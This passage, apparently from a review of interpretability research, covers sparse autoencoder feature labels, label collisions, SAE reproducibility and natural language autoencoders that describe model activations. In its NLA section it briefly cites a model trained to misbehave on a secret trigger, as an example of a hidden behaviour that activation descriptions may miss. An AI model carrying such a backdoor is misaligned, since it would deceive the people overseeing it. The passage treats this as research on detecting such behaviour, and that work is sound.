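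Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observing a model may never settle what an intervention will do. As a toy example, suppose a network contains two numbers, x and y, that are always equal when it processes ordinary text. Three different networks could then produce exactly the same outputs:

| Output of the network | Output when x = y = 5 | Change if y alone rises by 1 |
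|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | +1 |
| 2x | 10 | 0 |
| 3x − y | 10 | −1 |

More ordinary text would not distinguish these networks, because x and y would still be equal. An intervention separates them, and its effect can be positive, negative or zero.

Guo and colleagues removed SAE features one at a time from models in the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and compared two ways of predicting whether each removal would make the tested answer more or less likely. Predictions based on how a feature's activity varied with the answer were right in 17–35% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to a small internal change, were right in 91–97%. The first method may have done worse than a coin toss partly because it used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for features that were active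 only earlier.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The study tested statistical predictions rather than verbal labels, but labels written from passages that activate a feature are based on the same kind of evidence.

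Sometimes a label correctly predicts how changing a feature will affect the model's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied a feature of Llama 3.1 8B labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But a feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This effect matched the feature's actual activity, which seems to depend on the letters "coff", rather than its label. These few chosen examples don't show how often labels go wrong in this way, but they do show that an intervention can expose a mistake that a few typical passages would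 not reveal.

### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may not identify a feature, because it may describe many others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one neuron or feature has several meanings.

McCann reanalyzed labels that Samuel Marks and colleagues had written by hand for SAE features of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M:

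| | Number | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 722 | 100% |
| Different labels | 235 | – |
| Features that share a label with at least one other | 593 | 82.1% |
| Features that share a label with at least nine others | 291 | 40.3% |
| Features labelled "plural nouns" | 101 | 14.0% |

The features labeled "plural nouns" come from 18 layers, so a reader who knew both the label and the layer would still have five or six candidates on average.

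The information lost in this way can be measured in bits, as with the colour words. Suppose somebody picks one of *N* features at random and tells you only its label. F is the feature and A is the label. Before you hear the label, your uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits. If *n* features share the label, log₂ *n* bits remain afterwards. The information that labels give about features is therefore

I(F;A) = log₂ *N* − (the average of log₂ *n* over all the features)

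As a small example, suppose there are eight features and four labels:

| Label | Features with this label | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 4 | 2 |
| past-tense verbs | 2 | 1 |
| "she" | 1 | 0 |
| "he" | 1 | 0 |

Eight equally likely features give 3 bits of uncertainty. Half the time the label is "plural nouns" and 2 bits remain, a quarter of the time it is "past-tense verbs" and 1 bit remains, and the rest of the time no uncertainty remains. On average 1.25 bits remain, so the labels supply 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits. If each label covered two features instead, 1 bit would always remain and the labels would supply 2 bits.

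Four labels can never supply more than that. In general, *k* labels can supply at most log₂ *k* bits:

I(F;A) ≤ log₂ *k*

To see why, let *p* be the share of features that have a particular label, so that *n* = *pN*. Hearing that label removes log₂ *N* − log₂ *pN* = log₂(1/*p*) bits of uncertainty, and I(F;A) is the average of this amount over all features. The average of the logarithms of some numbers is never greater than the logarithm of their average, so I(F;A) is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/*p*. Each label contributes *p* × 1/*p* = 1 to that average, and there are *k* labels, so the average is *k* and I(F;A) is at most log₂ *k*.

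Identifying one of the 722 real features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits. The labels supplied 6.65 of them, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely features. Since 235 labels can supply at most log₂ 235, or 7.88, bits, about 1.6 of the missing bits come from having too few labels, and about 1.2 from using some labels much more than others.

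The 82.1% figure comes from one set of human-written labels that concentrates on a few grammatical topics, so it is not an estimate for SAE features in general. The 15 most common labels all concern number or gender, such as "plural subjects", "promotes singular verbs" and "he". Features from such a narrow range are bound to share labels more often than a random sample would. On the other hand, McCann counted only identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels although they mean nearly the same thing.

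Some sharing of labels may also be harmless. If a network passes the same concept through several layers, the features that represent it in those layers should have the same label. McCann expects features to share machine-written labels even more often than human-written ones but did not measure this.

The people who wrote the labels could sometimes describe a feature more precisely than its label does. They added notes to 70 features, recording, for example, that one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra and another in several languages. More than half of the notes contain qualifications, such as "mainly" or "except", that are missing from the labels.

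### Are there enough names?

If names can be any length, there are enough for every feature, as the earlier count of five-word strings suggested, but the labels in use are short. Ronge and colleagues report that the largest SAE in Anthropic's 2024 study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model had about 34 million features. By the inequality above, telling them all apart requires about 34 million different labels, or about 25 bits per label.

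A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 400 million ordered two-word labels, which is more than the number of features in any published list and nearly 12 times the number in Anthropic's. Most of these labels make no sense, but adding a third word raises the total to 8 trillion. If only one in 100,000 of those made sense, there would still be 80 million usable labels.

The labels that McCann studied averaged about three words, which allows enough combinations to give every feature a unique name. Some features shared a label because the labels were not precise enough. Even a unique name, though, is not necessarily a good description.

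### Testing labels against similar features

An ordinary detection score can't reveal this lack of precision. If two features are active on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score, however high it is. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label can separate a feature from its closest neighbours:

1. Find the features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature being tested.
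2. For each of these neighbours, find pairs of passages, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only the neighbour.
3. Show the judge the original feature's label and ask how likely each passage is to activate it.
4. Calculate how often the right passage gets the higher rating.

Suppose the closest neighbour of the coffee feature labelled "hot drinks" responds to tea. The label gets a high detection score because random passages seldom mention either drink. But it doesn't help the judge choose between a passage about coffee and one about tea, so its discrimination score is about 0.5. The label "coffee" would score close to 1.

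McCann estimates that this would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, and has not yet tried it on real labels. Another proposal, which needs less compute, is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. It seems too crude, because it penalises accurate labels for features that are alike, and changing one word in each label would avoid the penalty without making the labels any clearer.

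The closest existing test is in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Two mid-sized language models wrote one-sentence labels for randomly chosen features in eight other models, and each judged the other's labels. The scores, again in AUC (where 0.5 is chance), ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 when the judge had to tell activating passages from random ones. They ranged from only 0.64 to 0.71 when the other passages activated a feature with a similar direction. The labels still beat guessing in this harder test, but their advantage was about a third smaller on average. Stronger models might write better labels.

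In GPT-2, one model's labels scored 0.47 for the 100 features whose removal harmed the network most. A change to the sparse autoencoder's design raised the score to 0.73, which suggests that the low score was partly due to the features.

### Writing more specific labels

Labels can improve a good deal if their authors get to test them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to write labels by checking each attempt against the feature. The model proposed several labels, another model wrote texts to match each one, and the researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. They then trained the first model to prefer the labels that worked over plausible ones that did not. The table gives its score for how well texts written from a label activated the feature, in two layers of each of three models:

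| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default labels | GPT-5's labels | Trained model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 21.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 27.8% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 33.9% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 27.9% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 37.6% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16.2% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

In one case, the default label described web development and programming in general, and a text written from it did not activate the feature at all. The trained model used more specific existing words, naming the programming language Dart and some of its components. A matching text activated the feature more strongly than any example Neuronpedia had on record.

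The labels also became easier to tell apart. In a sample of 2,000 Llama features, He and colleagues measured how often features with very different directions had similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for labels written by Claude and 3.7% for those written by the trained model. For example, two features that had both been labeled as "technical terms" of some kind were relabeled, one as HTML and CSS elements and the other as code for filling and updating databases.

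The training rewards a label for the single strongest response it produces, so the model might learn to describe only a feature's most extreme examples. Paulo and colleagues found a similar problem with labels based only on the strongest passages. Even the best labels in the table leave plenty of room for improvement. The reason may be that the descriptions are still wrong, that a short label is not enough, or that some features have no single meaning.

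Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models to label a feature from its direction, without using any passages. Their best model agreed with existing labels for 52.3% of a broad sample of features, but a much smaller model agreed for only about 5% of features in a late layer. The existing labels were also machine-written, so a label that differs from them is not always wrong. One feature's existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the word that activated it most was always "forever", which was the trained model's label. A single English word fit this feature better than the longer phrase.

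Better procedures can also reduce vague wording. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pizza ingredients, other Italian food or both, and suggest that a formal language might work better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features in a structured language, and its labels were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) kept ordinary language but had AI agents propose competing labels and test them on new prompts, which gave sharper labels than a single attempt.

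More specific labels don't necessarily make it easier to predict the effect of changing a feature. He et al. scored their labels separately for how well they described what activates a feature and how well they described its influence on the model's output. In the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the activation score stayed above 80%, while the output score kept falling and was lowest in the deepest layer tested.

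## When a label fails, is the word missing or is the feature badly drawn?

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Most researchers would call it a mixture of two concepts that already have good names, which would make the neuron the wrong thing to name. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a different reading by Nick Cammarata, who thinks the neuron detects one shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the network has a concept that English has no word for.

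The same doubt arises for any feature without a good label, and there are more than two possible explanations:

| Why the label fails | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| The labeller did a poor job | A better description in existing words predicts when the feature is active |
| People lack a word for the concept | The feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE, and people can learn it from examples but can't describe it briefly |
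| The SAE drew the feature badly | The feature vanishes or changes its boundaries when researchers change the SAE's size, design or random starting point |
| The feature does a job but has no topic | The texts that activate it have nothing in common, but removing it has a consistent effect on later layers |
| The concept needs several dimensions | A group of features makes sense together but not one at a time |

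A labeller can also miss what a feature represents by checking only the words it responds to, or only the words it promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that many early-layer features respond to a coherent group of input words, but hardly any push the model towards a coherent group of output words. The pattern is reversed in the late layers.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into three features, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text. Each has an adequate English description, so splitting doesn't create a shortage of words. But it means the number of concepts a network appears to have depends on the size of the SAE.

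Feature absorption is a bigger problem for labels. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of a direction for women's names and a direction specific to "Lily". The SAE could reconstruct it with both features, or it could combine both directions in the "Lily" feature and leave the general feature at zero. Training favours the second option because it reconstructs the activation equally well with one feature instead of two. The general feature then responds to women's names except "Lily". No language has a word for that group, but there is no good reason to coin one, because the exception comes from the SAE.

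Some gaps of this kind are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues examined a feature of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to stand for words beginning with *s* but missed 682 of them. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of these, but it also responded to "estanding", which does not begin with *s*, so this does not seem to be a simple case of absorption. The two features seem to be the model's own overlapping concepts, and neither quite matches a category based on first letters.

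### Do SAEs agree with one another?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers. If its features were already in the network, training from different numbers should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

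Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, had only 30% of their features in common. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One run on Pythia produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something quite different. A good label doesn't show that a feature will appear again after retraining. But features that appeared in more runs did have higher scores on average, so some hard-to-label features are probably accidents of one run.

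Agreement depends heavily on the set-up. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, fewer features and an older SAE design. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that SAEs with only 15 features matched on 93.3% of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each and reports that a GPT-2 feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, so a few extra runs can show which kind a feature is before anyone coins a word for it.

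### Do larger SAEs find the basic units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found two problems with the idea that larger SAEs should settle on a complete list of basic features. The reasoning behind that idea is that small SAEs might disagree because they have room for too few features.

Small SAEs miss some features that larger ones find. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it lacked.

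Large SAEs also combine separate concepts into single features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". An SAE with room for nine can have a separate feature for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training that rewards using fewer active features per input favours the larger list, although it adds no new colours or shapes.

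To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke the "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the "Einstein" feature may well include something the parts leave out. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

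English has names for both "blue square" and "blue", and for both "Einstein" and "scientist", so ease of naming can't show which concept in each pair is the network's own unit.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that basic units exist. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a list of *M*. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, every other well-behaved list sometimes needs at least *K* features, and any list shorter than *M* sometimes needs at least 2*K*. Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would need to say something like "sidewalktree, no sidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks work better once the situations vary.

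The theory predicts that larger SAEs should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Pairs of SAEs trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their features. Some general features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs, as splitting would suggest, but returned in larger ones. These results are encouraging, but many features still failed to match, and embedding models may differ from models that write text.

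In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between common and rare features in artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, combining about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. The reconstructions still captured 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look respectable. A concept that people have never needed a word for may well be rare in text too, and SAEs are worst at finding rare features.

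### Good labels for networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with randomized weights. In the larger models, labels for the two sets of features got similar fuzzing scores. The random versions had learned nothing, so a high score can't show that a feature represents something a network learned.

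This is probably because the text itself has structure, and a random network preserves some of it. The word "file" still produces much the same pattern whenever it occurs, and an SAE can find that pattern. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance.

Features of random networks also tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argue that this largely explains the scores, because "active on this word" is the easiest kind of label to write and test. They also point out that Bricken and colleagues tried the same control in 2023. Many of the features in that control responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.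 *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a method that works on a model's raw dimensions without an SAE. In 600 attempts on three untrained models, the method produced one candidate feature, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. In one version, they kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This SAE's labels scored about as well as a normal SAE's (0.87 against 0.90), and it was equally good at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

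That version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. A similarity of 0.6 is strong for directions described by more than 2,000 numbers, since two random ones are nearly always close to right angles. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems fair.

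### Days of the week

Some concepts don't fit on a list of single directions at all. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a group of GPT-2 features together arrange the days of the week in a cycle. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, mention the months of the year as another example. An idealised version places the seven days evenly around a circle, which takes two numbers per day:

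| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second number | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Someone who looked only at the first number would find a feature that responds most to Monday and less, but equally, to Tuesday and Sunday, which has no sensible name. If both axes were turned by the same angle, they would describe the circle just as accurately but give two different features that are equally hard to name. Paulo and Belrose suggest that differences between SAE runs may partly come from choices like this.

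An SAE could instead have seven features, one for each day. Every label would then be perfect, but the list would leave out the order of the days, such as Sunday being next to Monday. English has the words needed here, and it is a mistake to expect a separate name for each direction. "Day of the week" describes the whole circle, and "two days later" describes a turn of about 103 degrees.

The arrangement of features in an SAE also depends on the SAE's design, so it doesn't directly reflect the arrangement in the network. Costa and Tolooshams show that some designs push features that are active together towards right angles, while others let them overlap.

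### Concepts as sets

Zhang and colleagues try to make the idea of a good match precise. They treat a concept as a set of data points, such as all the pictures of birds in a collection, and a feature as the set of data points that activate it. Let C be the concept and θ the set of data points on which a feature is active, or on which several chosen features are all active at once. They define three strengths of match:

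- **Detection:** θ contains all of C, but may contain other things.
- **Separation:** θ contains all of C and nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation:** θ fits C closely across all possible activations, including ones that never occur in the data. The probability of a mismatch is at most some small number ε.

In a toy example, the data consist of four pictures:

| | Robin | Penguin | Bat | Aeroplane |
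|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | active | active | active | – |
| Feature B | active | active | – | active |
| Both at once | active | active | – | – |

Each feature detects birds, and the two together separate them. If both also responded to a toy kite, which isn't in the data, they would still separate birds but would approximate them less well.

The example also shows why concepts and features can match many-to-many. "Bird" corresponds to two features, and feature A corresponds to both birds and bats. Labelled alone, feature A looks like a muddle, but it does useful work in combination. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the best single feature matched a concept surrounded by others with an F1 score of 0.405, while seven features together reached 0.887. (F1 combines missed examples and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

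A human word can also lack a matching feature. In the standard SAE design, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a combination that covers two points must also cover everything between them. If a network stored temperature along a single direction, no combination of these features could pick out "extreme temperatures", because any that covered −20°C and 45°C would also cover 15°C.

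Zhang and colleagues then tested 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, using groups of words and word-pieces that begin with the same letters. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the examples. It closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for *b* also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something like "*b* near the start". When they went from a human concept to its feature and back, they reached the same concept only 0.3% of the time.

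These numbers would probably be higher for everyday concepts, since sorting words strictly by first letter is rarely useful to a language model. The features did have some familiar structure. When one feature's examples fell mostly inside those of another fairly specific feature, the second represented a broader category in 70% of cases, such as news media for Reuters and CNN. Some combinations of features produced groups that are easy to understand but have no everyday name. For example, the overlap between a feature for forms of "add" and one for sorting verbs covered adding, inserting and deleting.

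Defining concepts as sets lets us measure the mismatch between a label and a feature, but it doesn't explain the mismatch. "Women's names except Lily" is a set, so by this definition it is as much a concept as a chess idea that grandmasters had never thought of. Deciding whether an unnamed set deserves a word requires other evidence, such as whether the set reappears when the network is retrained.

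### Meanings that may not come apart

Holism about meaning is the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. If holism is true of language models, a word's meaning may have no separate parts to name. Grindrod defends holism against the suggestion that SAEs have found such parts, and that the meaning of "king" is therefore a sum of features such as masculine, royal and leader.

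He argues that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make them parts of its meaning. Someone could print every English word, cut each sheet into ten columns, and rebuild many words from shared columns, but the columns would have nothing to do with what the words mean. The features also don't look like parts of a meaning. In the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, one of the main features active on "growing" in a small model is for forms of "grow", which already contains almost the whole meaning. The others are for words ending in "-ing", words that lead to "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body.

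The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older objection to dividing meanings into parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, we should be able to say what the something else is. But anything that picks out only red things already picks out only coloured things, so "coloured" adds nothing.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism leaves no clear way to say that two speakers, or two models, mean similar things by a word, since their whole networks of relations differ. Grindrod answers by comparing each word's nearest neighbours, as Thompson and colleagues did across languages. He also needs the meanings in a model to be countable, although another direction always lies between any two directions. He replies that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". That is plausible for those two, but less so for "warm" and "hot", and he accepts that some meanings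 may be continuous.

He also offers little evidence against the view that meanings have parts, only one worked example and some lists of mostly machine-written labels. If meanings had no parts at all, it would be surprising that SAEs trained on different texts share as many features as Peng and colleagues found, and that strengthening one feature made Claude talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. Grindrod notes, though, that such experiments use unnaturally high strengths.

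Even if holism is right, it doesn't rule out labels. On Grindrod's account, features belong to the same network of relations as words. English speakers can use a word without spelling out all its relations to other words, and a label could pick out a feature in the same way.

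## Do longer descriptions capture what short labels miss?

A short label describes only one feature, and the SAE may have divided the activation into features badly. A longer text could describe the whole activation, including anything that no single feature captures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tests this most directly. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and another reconstructs the activation from that text alone. The reconstructions recover most of the variation in the activations, even though many statements in the text are false.

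### How the method works

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text about it. The reconstructor, a shortened copy, reads this text and produces a new list of numbers. It has no access to the original activation or the input that produced it.

Training tries to make the new list match the original. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average over many activations of

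‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the same squared error as in the SAE example: the differences between the two lists, squared and added up.

The reconstructor learns through small adjustments that reduce this error. The verbalizer needs a different procedure because it outputs words, which can't change by small amounts. It writes several texts about the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write texts like those that gave the best reconstructions.

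The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this in two ways.

The first was a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to summarize the four or five features a language model would represent while predicting the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude had only the snippets, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained.

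The second was a penalty for drifting away from the style of the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's reward for a text is

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from what they were after the warm start, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Odd wording therefore pays only if it improves the reconstruction enough.

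### How much of an activation survives

Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average error of always guessing the mean)

As a toy example, suppose each activation is a single number and the verbalizer can write only "low" or "high":

| Activation | Text | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing the mean, 4 |
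|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | low | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | high | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | high | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | | | 1 | 5 |

The FVE is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The two words convey most of the variation, but a reader who sees "low" can't tell whether the activation was 1 or 3.

In the real NLAs, the FVE was around 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. The texts also became more informative, though some of the gains were small. For example, a judge who classified the input using only the text about Claude Opus 4.6's activation was right 83% of the time before reinforcement learning and 86% after. The texts generally agreed with SAE features from the same activations and were often more specific than the features' broad labels.

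### What is in the missing share?

When the FVE is 0.7, some of the missing 30% would probably disappear with more training, since the FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. The missing 30% is therefore not the share of a model's concepts that people lack words for. Limited text length seems to matter less, since in one experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a mild penalty on length made the texts 28% shorter without lowering the FVE.

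Some of the rest may be fine detail, like the difference between 1 and 3 in the toy example. English can express exact quantities, but a short paragraph has no room for thousands of them. The score also fails to reflect some information that the text conveys, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and always has length 1. If the reconstructor guesses north, its squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. Now suppose the text correctly narrows the direction to north or south. That rules out half the possibilities, but a guess of north still has an error of either 0 or 4, so the average is still 2 and the score does not improve.

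Finally, the verbalizer may be unable to put part of the missing share into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. The model might be unable to state the trigger even though other tools could detect it in the activations. They don't know how common such cases are.

The size of the missing share is a poor guide to its importance. A model's representation of a user as lying might account for a tiny part of the variation, while the last word of the input accounts for a large part. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs of this problem. As their NLAs' reconstructions improved during training, the texts became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a passage's author had lived. They suggest that details more useful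 for reconstruction displaced this information. Their basic NLA also read only one layer, so even with a perfect FVE it would have missed whatever the model represented elsewhere.

### Counting the bits

A calculation shows that a paragraph could not convey so much of a list of thousands of numbers if the numbers were unrelated to one another.

Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, has activations of 3,584 numbers. Suppose that these numbers varied independently, by equal amounts and in a bell-shaped pattern (an isotropic Gaussian). Describing one of them so that a share D of its variance remains unexplained takes at least

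½ log₂(1/D) bits

One bit can reduce the unexplained share to a quarter, and two bits can reduce it to a sixteenth. An FVE of 0.70 leaves D = 0.3, which takes about 0.87 bits per number. For the whole activation, that is

(3584/2) × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 3,110 bits

Each text for this model has at most 150 tokens, drawn from a list of roughly 150,000. Each token carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so a whole text carries at most about 2,580 bits. Even a perfect code that used every possible string of tokens, including gibberish, could reach an FVE of only about 0.63.

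Readable English carries much less than that, because each word is partly predictable from the words before it. If it carried 4 bits per token, 150 tokens would supply 600 bits, and the highest possible FVE would be about 0.21. But NLAs for this model have reached 0.70 or higher.

This is possible because activations are highly structured. If all the variation were spread equally over 500 directions instead of 3,584, an FVE of 0.70 would take only about 430 bits. Real activations don't vary this evenly, but their structure still reduces the number of bits needed. The reconstructor is also a language model, so it has already learned a lot about which activations go with which kinds of text. The English description only has to pick out one of the activations that are likely to occur.

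The calculation doesn't show that the words are true. If two people agree that "it's raining" means "buy bread", the message carries the same number of bits whether or not it is raining.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

If the words mean what they seem to mean, changing them should change the activation in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus began the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit.

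The researchers edited this text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then steered Opus, which means that they added this direction to its activation, at the line break only:

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

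This is good evidence that the text had picked out something that affected the rhyme, but weaker evidence that it described a plan correctly, because a direction built from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely. Opus's behaviour didn't change when the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference. The replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, using a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

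A second experiment avoided the problem with "mouse". The user asked Opus for a random odd number, but Opus's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers were penalized. Steering with the difference made Opus give odd numbers much more often and worked better than steering in a random direction. The edit changed only the text's description of the reward, so the result is harder to explain as a word becoming more likely. But Opus's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

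### False statements that help the reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the texts' claims about the model's input, because anyone can compare these with the input itself. For Opus 4.6, the input supported 64% of the claims about its themes, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the truth. For example, one text named a particular Korean historical source that never appeared in the passage, which was about Korean historical records.

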